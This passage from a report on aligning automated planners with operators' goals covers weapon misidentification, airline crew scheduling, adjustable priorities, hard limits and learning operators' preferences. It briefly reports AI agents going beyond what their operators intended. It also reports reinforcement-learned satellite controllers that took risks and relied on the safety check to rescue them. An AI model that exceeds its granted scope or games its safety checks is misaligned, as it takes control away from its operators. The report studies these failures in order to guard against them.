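An automated system that misidentifies a target can kill people even when there is no visible conflict between the system and its operators. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. In April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as an incoming missile, killing the pilot.

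The operators wanted to destroy enemy missiles and spare friendly aircraft, and the designers had built the system to do the same. Neither would have chosen to fire if the aircraft had been correctly identified. The operators readily accepted the system's classification under time pressure, which is closer to automation bias than to a clash of goals.

A disagreement about goals can still hide inside an identification system, in the amount of evidence it requires. Suppose that p is the probability that a radar track is a hostile missile, M is the harm from letting a missile through, and F is the harm from shooting down a friendly aircraft. Firing causes less expected harm when

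p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F ÷ (F + M)

If designers consider a missed missile four times as bad as a friendly loss, they would set the system to fire when the probability that a target is a missile exceeds 0.2. An operator who considers the two equally bad would fire only above 0.5. At a probability of 0.3, they would disagree even with identical data. A British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad because they covered weapons from all over the world. This could reflect a choice to risk friendly aircraft rather than miss a missile, but it could equally be a poor description of the threat in Iraq. The shootdowns are weak evidence of goal misalignment because they fit either explanation.

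### What aircraft accidents say about planners

Most of the well-documented deaths involve flight control or identification systems, not planners. The accidents above killed 684 people, including 264 at Nagoya, the only one that clearly meets all three conditions, which involved an autopilot. Because these cases are famous accidents rather than a sample, they cannot be used to estimate a rate for planners, or even for autopilots. The crews in the three incidents before Nagoya survived after also applying controls against their autopilots.

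An autopilot can change an aircraft's balance within 18 seconds without anyone's approval. A planner like the one in OPS-USERS needs the operator's approval before a new plan takes effect, which leaves a chance to stop a mistake. But an operator who approves a misaligned plan may not get the physical warning that a pilot working against an autopilot gets through the control wheel, because the vehicles do exactly what the screen showed.

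Of the systems in these accidents, TCAS is the most like a planner, since it works out coordinated moves for two aircraft in a few seconds. But its goal is narrow, and almost nobody in an aircraft would dispute it. A planner that divides vehicles between searching and tracking has to make choices that reasonable operators disagree about.

Few deaths have been linked to planners, but this is not strong evidence that planners are safe. When an airliner crashes, investigators recover its recorders and publish what happened. If a rescue team finds a casualty an hour late because the plan favoured covering more ground, there may be no inquiry and no record of the plan the operator would have chosen. The accidents do support the claim that a correction that leaves the automation's goal in place can provoke more of the behaviour the operator is trying to stop.

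In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended. Such agents choose their own steps towards a goal, so they are more like planners than an autopilot is, but the incidents did not happen in time-critical operations.

### Southwest's crew scheduler

The collapse of Southwest Airlines' operations in December 2022 involved SkySolver, a program the airline used to assign pilots and flight attendants to flights. After a winter storm, Southwest cancelled 16,900 flights over 11 days and stranded more than two million passengers, according to ch-aviation's *Southwest hit with 140mn fine after storm cancellations*. When the airline cancels a flight, its crew may be in the wrong city for their next one, so the program has to find a replacement crew for that next flight and new work for the original crew.

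Southwest had cancelled some flights in advance, as it usually does before a storm, but the weather was worse and more widespread than expected, and the airline had to cancel many more at short notice. Andrew Watterson, its chief operating officer, explained in Travel Weekly's *Did an unrealistic schedule precede Southwest's meltdown?* that these late cancellations overwhelmed SkySolver. Once the program fell behind, the airline could not catch up. It could not properly reassign crew members because the system had not recorded earlier changes to their schedules.

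This account points to two connected faults, slow processing and inaccurate data. A hypothetical example shows how the first can lead to the second. Suppose that 100 crew changes arrive every hour and the system can process 80. After ten hours, 200 changes are waiting, and a new one will wait two and a half hours. If the airline moves a pilot from Denver to Chicago at 6 p.m., the system will still show the pilot in Denver until 8:30 p.m. Any assignment the software gives this pilot before then may work very well from Denver but be impossible from Chicago. Staff then have to correct it by hand, and if nobody records the correction, the software will base the next assignment on another wrong location.

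Watterson also said that SkySolver was good at changing schedules for future flights but had a functional gap, which the volume of late cancellations exposed. This is a case of brittleness. Other US airlines also used SkySolver, and none had a collapse on this scale in the same storm, which suggests the trouble lay partly in how Southwest organised its crews and connected its systems.

There is much less reason to think the objective function was at fault. Southwest's schedulers wanted legal, workable assignments that would get aircraft flying again. Watterson's explanation concerns volume, missing records and a missing capability, and does not suggest that SkySolver wrongly prioritized, for example, cost over getting stranded crews back to work. Travel Weekly's headline raised the possibility of an overambitious flight schedule, but management would have set that schedule before the software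 assigned anyone.

The explanation comes from Southwest, which had an interest in how the public understood the failure. The government's $140 million penalty does not establish whether the explanation is correct, because it concerned the treatment of passengers. Southwest accepted the settlement without agreeing with the findings. The US Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025), which amended the penalty, is also based on rules about unfair practices and customer service, not on software design.

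On the available evidence, Southwest's collapse does not meet the test for goal misalignment. It also unfolded over days, although individual decisions about crews were urgent. Investigators could look for a hidden difference in goals by rerunning the scheduler on the same disruption with complete and current crew records, then asking the people who managed the recovery to rank its best assignments against other feasible ones. If they still preferred the others, the objective function would be part of the cause. Without that comparison, it is doubtful that better weights in the objective function would have helped, because the program lacked the crews' locations.

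## Changing the planner's goals and limits during a mission

When a planner's objective function no longer fits the mission, the most direct remedy is to let the operator change it. This works only if the operator can express the new priorities in a form the planner accepts, and do so before the next order arrives.

### Choosing priorities from a list

Clare and colleagues tested the idea by adapting the OPS-USERS test bed. They split 30 participants into three groups of ten. The first group had the original fixed objective function, the second could choose one priority from a list of five, and the third could choose any combination. The five priorities were covering area, carrying out search tasks the operator had created, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets, and saving fuel.

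Items that participants chose had a weight of 1.0. Items they did not choose had a weight of 0.05, except for destroying targets, which had a weight of zero. Participants could not set values in between, because people who adjust a number from a starting point often adjust it too little.

Everyone flew two 20-minute missions with ten hidden targets. In one, the orders stayed the same throughout: track every target found and destroy the hostile ones. In the other, they changed every five minutes, moving from searching to tracking to destroying hostile targets. Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, reports the averages for the mission with changing orders:

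| | Fixed objective | One priority | Any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area searched | 59.5% | 61.1% | 62.7% |
| Targets found, out of 10 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 8.9 |
| Time that targets were tracked | 87.5% | 85.0% | 88.5% |
| Targets found in the first five minutes | 5.8 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Operators who destroyed a target against orders | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Chat questions answered correctly | 70% | 85% | 95% |
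| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Time the operator was busy | 44.9% | 45.8% | 40.8% |

Overall mission performance did not differ significantly between the groups, but the one-priority group found more targets in the first five minutes, when the order was to cover as much area as possible. Clare and colleagues thought having to pick a single goal had focused the planner on it. However, the group did not cover significantly more area in that time, so it is unclear how this focus would have produced the extra targets.

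The operators who could pick only one item included the only three who destroyed a target while orders forbade it. This group also changed its settings far more often, an average of 28.3 times per mission against 12.4 for the any-combination group. Its members had to keep switching to get an acceptable plan, and Clare and colleagues suspected that this had led to the mistakes. Three violators are weak evidence, since three scattered at random among the 30 participants would all have landed in the same group about 9% of the time.

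The any-combination group seemed more aware of the situation. It answered more questions correctly and was better at reclassifying unknown targets when intelligence arrived by chat. In the mission with changing orders, it reclassified 90% of these targets correctly, compared with 47% for the fixed group. A flaw in the interface may explain part of that gap. The fixed planner kept proposing strikes while strikes were forbidden, and the button for refusing one also relabelled the target as unknown, which gave the fixed group extra work and probably confused some of them. The flaw cannot explain the whole gap, because the fixed group also did worse when strikes were allowed from the start (40% compared with 65%).

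### How much the experiment supports

Clare counted about 36 statistical tests in the analysis, so one or two would be expected to look significant by chance even if the three versions were equally good. After a strict correction, the main remaining differences were that the any-combination group rated its own performance and confidence higher than the fixed group did, and that the one-priority group changed its settings more. The early lead in finding targets and the better awareness were no longer statistically significant.

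The lack of a difference in overall performance is weak evidence too. Participants in the same group typically differed by about ten percentage points in the area they searched. With ten people per group, a comparison of two groups in one mission could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more. If adjustable priorities had increased the area searched by five points, the experiment would probably not have detected it.

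The overall measures were also a poor test of alignment. They counted searching, tracking and destroying over the whole 20 minutes, regardless of the current orders. An operator who followed orders by neglecting tracking in the first five minutes therefore lost tracking time. The separate check on tracking between minutes 10 and 15, when it had top priority, also found no significant difference.

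All groups found more targets when the orders changed than when they stayed the same, which is surprising if outdated weights do serious harm. The fixed group found 9.0 targets when the orders changed, up from 7.2. Clare suggested that the new orders reminded people what to do, but acknowledged that the missions might have differed in difficulty because the targets followed different paths.

The participants were mostly students, with an average age of 21, and only one had military experience. An earlier experiment on the test bed found no difference in performance between people with and without such experience, but officers who work under rules of engagement every day might make fewer forbidden strikes than students with 45 minutes of training.

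Operators in the any-combination group rated their own performance at 3.7 to 3.9 out of 5, against 2.8 to 3.0 for the fixed group, but their missions did not go measurably better and they were no more satisfied with the planner's plans. Being able to change the weights may have made them feel more in control than they were.

The case for adjustable priorities is stronger on workload, because neither adjustable version significantly increased the time operators spent busy or comparing plans. In Clare's regression analysis, each change of settings was associated with an extra 0.4 percentage points of busy time, or about five seconds in a 20-minute mission. At that rate, 12 changes would take about a minute and 28 would take more than two minutes. The estimate shows only that busier operators made more changes, but it gives an idea of the scale.

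Clare and colleagues left open whether participants had found better settings for each moment or had only moved away from a poor default. If the default was the problem, the designers could have fixed it before the mission, and operators would not have needed to adjust anything. Comparing the participants' results with those from a fixed objective function that the designers had tuned for these missions would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

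### What on-or-off weights cannot express

The orders at minute 5 made searching two quadrants the first priority and tracking the second. Nobody in the experiment could enter those priorities into the planner. The any-combination group could tick both items, which gave them equal weight, or tick only searching, which gave tracking one-twentieth the weight of searching.

An invented choice between three plans shows the cost. Suppose the operator's real weights are 0.7 for searching and 0.3 for tracking:

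| | Searching | Tracking | Score with only searching ticked | Score with both ticked | Operator's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan C | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| Plan D | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 0.74 |
| Plan E | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1.45 | 0.64 |

The operator wants plan D, but the planner proposes C if the operator ticks only searching, and E if the operator ticks only tracking or both. The operator's best option is to tick only searching and accept a loss of 0.05. Clare and colleagues suggested letting operators rate each item high, medium or low, or rank the items. Here, a medium weight of 0.5 on tracking would give plan D a score of 1.10, ahead of 1.00 for C and 0.98 for E. But each extra level gives the operator another decision to make, and the experiment cannot show whether the extra levels would be worth the time.

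Three of the 20 participants who could adjust the planner's priorities complained that it seemed to favour some of the items they had ticked over others. Clare attributed this to a possible fault in the planner or its design, but it could also happen in a planner that works perfectly. If two plans differ by 0.02 in area covered and by 0.40 in tracking, equal weights make the choice depend almost entirely on tracking. To give two goals equal influence, an operator would need to know how much the available plans differ on each, and those differences change each time the planner replans.

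Designers have not settled how operators should enter priorities. Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026), in *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, describe a fighter cockpit from which pilots manage several drones. Pilots set the objectives and priorities, and a planner works out the rest. The paper explains in detail the displays for comparing plans but says little about how pilots would enter their preferences. Fighter pilots have yet to evaluate the design.

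### Weights and hard limits

A weight lets the planner trade one goal against another, while a hard limit rules out every plan that violates it, however good otherwise. The order to destroy nothing should be a hard limit, because no amount of extra searching makes up for an unlawful strike. Saving fuel should be a weight, since it may be worth using a little more fuel to keep tracking a target.

This is probably why the test bed gave strikes a weight of zero instead of 0.05, so that they add nothing to the score. If the armed aircraft had no other task, even a strike weighted at 0.05 would score higher than doing nothing, and the planner would propose it.

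A zero weight removes the reward for striking but, unlike a true limit, does not forbid it. A planner might still propose a strike for another reason, for example because destroying a target would free the vehicle tracking it. As a second safeguard, the test bed required the operator to approve every launch.

The fixed group had to rely on approval alone to control the planner's strikes. All ten of its members had to refuse at least one strike in the mission with changing orders, and nine had to refuse two or more. The other two groups refused only one strike in all their missions. None of the fixed group approved a forbidden strike, but three people in the one-priority group did. Perhaps operators were less suspicious of a strike request when they had just chosen that priority themselves.

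Limits protect against a misjudged trade-off. Suppose a direct route is worth 0.90 and has a 30% chance of detection, while a detour is worth 0.70 and has a 5% chance. With a weight w on the risk, the scores are

direct route = 0.90 − 0.30w

detour = 0.70 − 0.05w

The planner chooses the direct route whenever w is below 0.8. If the designers set w at 0.5 but the operator would set it at 2, the planner takes the direct route, which is worth 0.30 by the operator's weight, instead of the detour, which is worth 0.60. A 10% limit on the chance of detection prevents this loss of 0.30 whatever the value of w. The operator only has to know that a 30% chance of detection is too high, without working out how much intelligence one percentage point of risk is worth.

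The same limit can exclude a good plan. A third route worth 0.88, with an 11% chance of detection, would score 0.66 by the operator's weight and beat the detour, but its risk is slightly over the limit. Worse, a new radar might raise the risk to 12% on the detour and higher on every other route. The planner would then have no plan to offer, although the operator would value the detour at 0.46 and might much prefer it to leaving the aircraft on the ground.

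How bad this is depends on what the planner does next. If it reports that no plan fits and identifies the limit responsible, the operator can decide whether to relax it. If it only drops the task from the schedule, the operator may not find out why. Several participants in the test-bed experiment had a milder version of this problem when the planner rejected a task without explaining which constraint prevented it. Clare recommended that future versions give the reason.

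### Bounded autonomy in the STARS programme

The US Air Force Research Laboratory encountered the difference between weights and limits when it developed software for satellites that inspect other satellites. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-year programme, STARS, in which a neural network steers the inspecting satellite. The network learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions in a simulation and receiving rewards for good results. Its goals are built in during training, so changing them afterwards is harder than changing a number in a formula.

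The team had hoped to let operators reweight the mission's goals in real time. It trained networks that could follow a range of weightings, and these used much less fuel than earlier networks while still inspecting well. But the method was not mature enough to include in the operators' interface, so operators instead choose among networks trained in advance with different priorities, such as a cautious one that saves fuel and a more aggressive one.

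They have much more say over the limits. A separate program checks every command from the network before the satellite carries it out. The limits cover such things as the distance to other spacecraft, speed, battery charge, temperature, and keeping sensitive instruments pointed away from the sun. If a command is safe, it goes through unchanged. If not, the program usually finds the permitted command closest to the one the network wanted:

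applied command = the u that minimises ‖u − u_wanted‖², among all u that respect the limits

If the network outputs an approach speed of 3 metres per second and the limit at that distance is 1, the satellite approaches at 1. This method does not work for some limits, including the one on total fuel use, and for those the program switches to a backup controller.

Operators can change the value of a limit, switch it off, or drag it up or down a list to change its priority. The ranking could help when limits conflict, since the operator has already indicated which matters more.

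A limit of this kind doesn't change the network's goals. Hobbs and colleagues report that networks trained with the safety check in place went into risky situations and relied on the check to get them out, unless the training penalised them for triggering it. A satellite controlled by such a network can appear to behave well as long as the limits hold. If an operator loosens a limit by a few metres to allow a closer look, the network may use all of the extra room, because staying back is not one of its goals.

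The checks take none of the operator's time while they run, and most versions took less than 2 milliseconds on processors of the kind spacecraft use. Hobbs and colleagues left studies with operators for later, so there are no figures for how long it takes to set the limits or how often people set them wrongly. An operator can drag an item up a list quickly, but probably needs longer to decide at short notice that the minimum distance should be 40 metres rather than 60.

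### Plays agreed in advance

People in a hurry seldom give each other weights or limits. For example, a team captain calls a play, and everyone already knows what it means. *Delegation Architectures* describes Playbook, an interface that Miller built on this idea for teams of unmanned combat aircraft.

In his example, the operator picks "Airfield Denial" from a menu. The operator and planner share a model of that task, in which the aircraft fly in, attack and fly out, perhaps after suppressing air defences. The operator then has to choose a target, home base, staging point and rendezvous point, and can leave everything else to the planner. Five selections, including the task itself, are therefore enough for a complete plan involving several aircraft. An operator who cares how the aircraft fly in can open that part of the play and specify, for example, a dispersed approach. If the targets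 are too far away for the fuel available, the planner reports that the plan is not feasible.

Five selections might take about 25 seconds, plus the time needed to decide on a target, if each took as long as a change of settings in the test-bed experiment. This is a guess, because Miller designed the prototype for planning before a mission and had not yet evaluated it rigorously with operators. He also warned that delegating to a poorly matched subordinate can make more work than it saves.

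Plays let designers and operators do the hard part of expressing a goal in advance, when they have time. They can debate for a week what "Airfield Denial" should include, and the operator can then invoke the result with a click. The weakness is that a situation may arise that no play covers. Clare and colleagues accepted that the method had worked in an experiment but thought it might be too restrictive for complex and uncertain missions.

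A play can also contain a misaligned objective. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (2022), a paper on a later system called IMPACT, describes an operator who calls a play for air surveillance of a building. Software then recommends a vehicle based on factors such as travel time and fuel use. If the operator would rather keep the fastest aircraft in reserve, calling the play does not convey that preference, so the operator has to add a constraint or choose another vehicle.

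*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments in which people supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. Participants could use plays, steer the robots by hand from point to point, or do both. The flexible interface improved performance. However, the game's goal never changes, so the result is better evidence about giving instructions quickly than about keeping up with new priorities.

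Miller's scheme also covers weights and limits. He lists five ways to delegate: state a goal, choose a plan, forbid certain actions or states, require certain actions or states, or give a policy that assigns values to different outcomes. In *Cooperation of Human and Artificial Intelligence on the Planning and Execution*, Strenzke (2019) used constraints to implement several kinds of delegation in a planner for helicopter missions. Eight German Army aviators tried it in simulated missions and found its advice more useful than hindering, though Strenzke considered eight people too few for firm statistical conclusions.

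Policies can also handle disagreement between levels of command. Miller's team built a system that shares out scarce communications capacity on a battlefield. Each commander says in advance how important different requests are, and each level has a rule for combining its own value with the one from below. In one example, a junior commander rates a request's importance at 0.9, but the next commander up overrides this with 0.5. The top commander rates it at 0.7 and the rule at that level is to average the two values, so the request ends up at 0.6. That may not be the right value, but the rules resolve the disagreement without the commanders having to confer during the mission.

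### Turning written requests into goals and limits

Operators can also instruct a planner through a language model, by writing a request instead of finding the right box or play. The software still has to turn the request into something a planner can optimise. *Semantic Constraint Synthesis for Adaptive Trajectory Optimization via Large Language Models* (2026), one of several recent proposals, translates mission requirements into mathematical constraints and program code. *PLUTO* (2026), which designs spacecraft trajectories, also checks the finished trajectory against the original request.

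The best error rates come from *OrbitTAMP* (Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues, 2026), which presents a planner for spacecraft that operate close to one another. In one example, the operator asks the spacecraft to drift towards a target, spend one orbit near it and withdraw, finishing within five orbits and putting saving fuel ahead of observing the target. A language model enters these instructions in a form with separate fields for priorities, hard limits, manoeuvres, durations and positions, and leaves blank any details of the manoeuvres that the operator did not mention. Other software fills in the blanks, here by choosing 2.5 orbits for the approach and 1.5 for the withdrawal, but it may not overwrite anything the operator said.

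The form separates limits, which determine which plans are allowed, from priorities, which rank the allowed plans. The operator ranks fuel, flight time, observation and safety margin without having to choose numerical weights. The planner compares plans on the first item, treats small differences as ties, and moves to the next item only to break a tie. The first priority can therefore outweigh all the others. If fuel is ranked first, a plan that uses clearly less fuel will win even if it gives up most of the observation time.

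If the operator does not mention a priority or a limit, the system uses a default. That default replaces any goal the operator has in mind but does not write down, such as keeping an unusually wide margin around a damaged target.

Takubo and colleagues tested the translation on three sets of 100 commands. They used the first set to develop the instructions for the language model. The second had new missions in the same style of wording, and the third used a terse style, like radio messages, that was new to the system. The table shows how often each method filled in the whole form correctly:

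| | Development set | New missions | Radio style |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, a large model | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, a small model | 75% | 78% | 70% |
| Ministral3-8B, a small model | 70% | 70% | 71% |
| Hand-written rules | 92% | 92% | 57% |

The small models matter because they could run on board a vehicle, which may have no connection to a large one. The first small model improved from 75% to 88% when a checking program sent faulty forms back for revision.

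A 2% error rate is impressive for one command, but errors add up over a mission. Suppose an operator gives 12 commands, about as many as the setting changes the any-combination group made in 20 minutes. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. With a small model that gets 75% of commands right, it is 97%. Not every mistake would change the plan, since a form counts as wrong even if only one field is wrong.

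The mistakes can be hard to see, because a misread request can still produce a workable plan. With the hand-written rules and radio-style commands, the system produced a valid trajectory for 85% of commands, but only 60% of commands produced one that did what the operator had asked. In about a quarter of cases, then, the spacecraft would have flown a safe and feasible path that did not do what the operator had asked, and checks on fuel, safety and physics would not have caught the error.

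These tests also made the task easier than it would be in practice. Takubo and colleagues generated the commands from templates so that they would know the correct answer to each. Real operators contradict themselves, leave things out and use words the designers did not expect. The commands were also written, so in spoken use any speech recognition errors would add to those in the table. *PEACE* (2026) tests a wider range of instructions on a simulated drone. Its 108 prompts, eight of them on safety violations, are meant to find recurring failures, not to measure an error rate.

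Sometimes the software understands a request correctly but no plan can satisfy it. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026), a paper on drone navigation, proposes changing the task as little as possible while keeping every safety limit. If a drone cannot reach a depot in three minutes without flying too close to a school, the software might allow it four minutes but would not let it fly closer. The software can then produce a plan instead of rejecting the request. But the smallest change to the task may not be the one the operator would prefer. If the delivery is useless after three minutes, the operator would want to cancel the flight or send another drone, so the software should ask before it relaxes the deadline.

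No operators took part in Takubo and colleagues' tests, so how much of an operator's time a request takes is unknown. Typing the 31-word request in their example at 40 words a minute would take about 47 seconds, and speaking it perhaps 12. The planner needed about 3 seconds to choose a sequence of manoeuvres with its faster method and 75 with the slower one. The operator should also read the completed form, since that is the best chance to catch a misread request. Ticking a box takes only about five seconds, so a written request makes most sense for something the designers did not put on the list, such as keeping one aircraft within reach of a damaged boat until help arrives.

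## Inferring the operator's priorities from their choices

Operators reveal something about their priorities whenever they accept, change or send back a plan. A planner can use these choices to estimate how much weight the operator gives each goal. This takes no extra time from the operator, who would be making the choices anyway. Engineers call the approach inverse reinforcement learning because it starts with actions and looks for a reward that would explain them, instead of the other way round.

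### Updating the estimate after each choice

A common method is Bayesian. The planner holds several candidate sets of weights and gives each a probability. After every choice, it asks how likely an operator with each set of weights would have been to choose that way, and updates:

new probability ∝ old probability × probability of the choice under those weights

It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

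Suppose an operator is searching buildings where gunmen may be hiding. At each one, the operator can wait for an armoured robot, which gives protection but takes time, or go in without it. The planner initially assigns a 50% probability to each of two profiles, "speed first" and "safety first". The operator goes in without the robot, a choice with a probability of 0.8 under the first profile and 0.3 under the second. Multiplying each by the initial 50% gives 0.40 and 0.15, so the probability of "speed first" rises to 0.40 ÷ 0.55, or 73%. A second such choice raises it to 88%.

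The probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3 rather than 1 and 0 because people are inconsistent. In one standard formula, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(κ × expected reward), where the reward depends on the candidate weights. If κ is zero, the operator chooses at random. As κ increases, the operator picks the best option more reliably.

A choice is weaker evidence if the operator was only following advice. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, use a model that allows for this:

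probability of accepting = t + (1 − t)q

Here t is the operator's trust, from 0 to 1, and q is the probability that the operator would have chosen the same option unprompted. At t = 0.7, a "speed first" operator accepts advice to go in unprotected with probability 0.94, and a "safety first" operator with probability 0.79. An acceptance therefore raises the planner's estimate of the probability of "speed first" only from 50% to 54%. If the operator had instead refused advice to use protection, the estimate would have risen to 73%, as much as after an unprompted choice. About 11 acceptances are needed to reach the 88% that two unprompted choices gave.

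A planner can infer the least about the goals of the operators who are most likely to approve a misaligned plan. If an operator accepts every plan, the planner's estimate of their goals could be almost as uncertain after hours of work as it was at the start.

The method also reacts slowly to new orders. After ten choices that favour speed, the planner assigns "speed first" a probability close to 1. Suppose an order then gives safety priority, and the operator starts using the robot at every building, a choice with probability 0.2 under "speed first" and 0.7 under "safety first". The planner needs eight of these choices to rate "safety first" as more likely. At one choice every 40 seconds, this takes more than five minutes, while the orders in the OPS-USERS experiment changed every five minutes. If the planner went back to 50% when the order arrived, a single choice would raise "safety first"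 to 78%, but someone would have to notify the planner of the order.

### A robot that adopts the operator's weights

The building search comes from the research of Bhat and colleagues. In another of their papers, *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), a simulated robot advises a simulated person on whether to use protection at each site. Both want to avoid injury and save time, but they may weight these goals differently. An unprotected encounter with a gunman costs 10 points of health, and using the armoured robot costs 10 points of time. If w is the weight on health, 1 − w the weight on time, and p the probability of a threat, then

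expected cost without protection = 10wp

expected cost with protection = 10(1 − w)

Going in unprotected is better whenever the health weight w is below 1 ÷ (1 + p). This threshold falls from about 0.77 when the risk p is 0.3 to about 0.59 when p is 0.7. A person with a weight of 0.7 and a robot with a weight of 0.5 would therefore agree on going in unprotected at the lower risk but disagree at the higher one.

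The full simulation, in which a drone also scans each site and revises the threat estimate, gave a similar result. Mismatched weights reduced trust when threats were common but did little harm when they were rare. A robot that learned the person's weights kept trust high in both cases. The simulated person lost trust whenever the advice turned out worse than the alternative by their own weights, so the loss of trust from mismatched weights was partly built into the simulation. The more informative result is that the size of the effect depends on the situation, as it does for loss.

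Even with matching weights, trust was generally low when the person and the robot were both extremely averse to risk. The robot chose what was best on average, while the person judged each piece of advice by its outcome. Suppose, ignoring the drone's scan, that both have a health weight of 0.9 and the chance of a threat is 0.3. The expected loss is 1 with protection and 2.7 without it, so the robot advises protection. But 70% of the time there is no threat, and the person sees only that the advice wasted time.

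Bhat and colleagues also ran two experiments with real people, 54 students in total. Each student flew three missions, searching 40 sites per mission. Waiting for the armoured robot took about 15 seconds, and meeting a gunman without it cost 5 points of health. The students made every decision themselves after seeing the drone's threat estimate and the advice. The adviser differed between missions:

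- One version did not learn and assumed that the student shared its weights.
- Another learned the student's weights and used them to predict the student's trust and behaviour, but still gave advice based on its own.
- The third learned the student's weights and adopted them.

In the first experiment, with 30 students, learning started from an estimate based on earlier participants from the same population. In the second, with 24, learning started with every weight equally likely.

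| | No learning | Learned, kept own weights | Adopted student's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good starting estimate** | | | |
| Average trust, 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Advice followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Intention to rely on it, 1 to 7 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **No starting estimate** | | | |
| Average trust, 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
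| Advice followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on it, 1 to 7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

When the starting estimate was good, aligning the adviser with each student brought no clear benefit. The only significant difference was that students intended to rely less on the adviser that adopted their weights than on the one that did not learn. Bhat and colleagues suggest that even small adjustments may have made the adapting adviser less predictable.

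When there was no starting estimate, adopting the student's weights raised trust and agreement, lowered workload and frustration, and led students to think they had performed better. Their measured performance did not differ significantly, but scores varied widely between students, and with 24 people the experiment could easily have missed a gain of a few points. The score combined remaining health and time using the weights each student had stated before the mission, so it reflected their own goals better than a score chosen by the experimenters would have.

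In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, which covers the same 24 students, Bhat and colleagues suggest that performance held up because people had enough information to decide well without the advice. The students followed the misaligned advisers at about 28 of 40 sites and overruled them at the rest. Misalignment therefore led to more effort and frustration rather than worse results. An operator supervising four vehicles has less attention to spare for overruling a planner and may lack a threat estimate that makes the right answer fairly obvious.

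Average trust was 0.73 for the adviser that started with a good estimate and never learned, and 0.65 for the one that started with no estimate and adapted. The comparison is loose because different students took part in the two experiments, but it suggests that designers who survey operators beforehand and set sensible defaults could get much of the benefit of learning during the mission, provided operators resemble one another. The participants were all students at one university, most preferred saving health to saving time, and none received new orders halfway through.

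### Imitating experts

Software can also imitate how experts choose without estimating their weights. Gombolay, Shah and colleagues did this for scheduling in *Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2016). If an expert sends a boat to task A while B and C wait, the software infers that the expert preferred A to B and A to C. It describes each task by features such as its deadline and distance, and learns which differences predict the expert's choice. Given new tasks, it compares them in pairs and schedules the one it predicts the expert would most strongly prefer to the others. The team tested the method on experts' decisions about assigning weapons to targets and allocating hospital resources.

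When software learns from an expert's choices, nobody has to write an objective function. This suits experts who can do the job but cannot put their priorities into numbers. However, the software learns the expert's habits without the reasons for them. An expert who always takes the nearest boat first might be saving fuel or trying to arrive before the boat moves. If fuel became plentiful, only an expert with the second reason would keep doing it, but the learned rule is the same in both cases.

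People also have preferences that they don't need the plan to prioritize. Gombolay, Bair and colleagues (2017), in *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors*, studied teams in which a robot scheduled work for itself and for people who liked some tasks more than others. When those preferences conflicted with efficiency, people were usually willing to give up the tasks they preferred to help the team work better. A planner that learned from the tasks they chose for themselves could therefore give those preferences too much weight. In the same experiments, people knew less about what their team was doing when the robot made more of the scheduling decisions. An operator who relies on a planner that has learned their habits may be less able to notice when those habits no longer suit the situation.

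Operators would sometimes reject advice even from a planner that imitated them perfectly. Hilburn, Westin and Borst (2014) tested this with air traffic controllers in *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?* They recorded how each controller kept aircraft apart in simulated traffic. Later they showed each controller the same traffic in disguised form, with the controller's own solution labelled as advice from automation. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than a colleague's different ones, but they rejected roughly a quarter of their own.

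Controllers may reject a planner's advice for at least two reasons other than misaligned goals. They may not solve the same problem the same way twice, or they may resist advice because they think it comes from a machine. Rejections caused by inconsistency are noise, so a planner should not revise its weights much after one of them. Resistance to machines is also no evidence about weights, but it would persist however well the planner learned. In either case, a planner that counts every rejection as a sign of misaligned goals will keep correcting an estimate that may already be right.

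### Matching triage software to a medic

DARPA's In the Moment programme aims to match software to a person in medical triage, the decision about whom to treat first. The programme covers choices on which experts disagree, which DARPA (2025) contrasts with tasks that have a clear right or wrong answer. DARPA (2022) planned to use a numerical score of how closely software matches a human decision-maker to predict whether people would trust the software.

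The researchers measure a few of medics' attributes in advance, using invented cases, rather than inferring their weights by watching them at work. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes two of these attributes: how strongly someone favours saving the most lives, and how strongly they favour patients likely to recover good function. A medic who scores high on the first might treat several moderately injured people instead of one who is severely wounded.

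One answer says little about a person, so the researchers combine several into a probability distribution that shows how often the person leans each way. They then compare it with the software's distribution using Jensen–Shannon divergence:

divergence(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M is the average of P and Q

Jensen-Shannon divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If a medic favours saving the most lives in 80% of cases and the software does so in 20%, the divergence is about 0.28.

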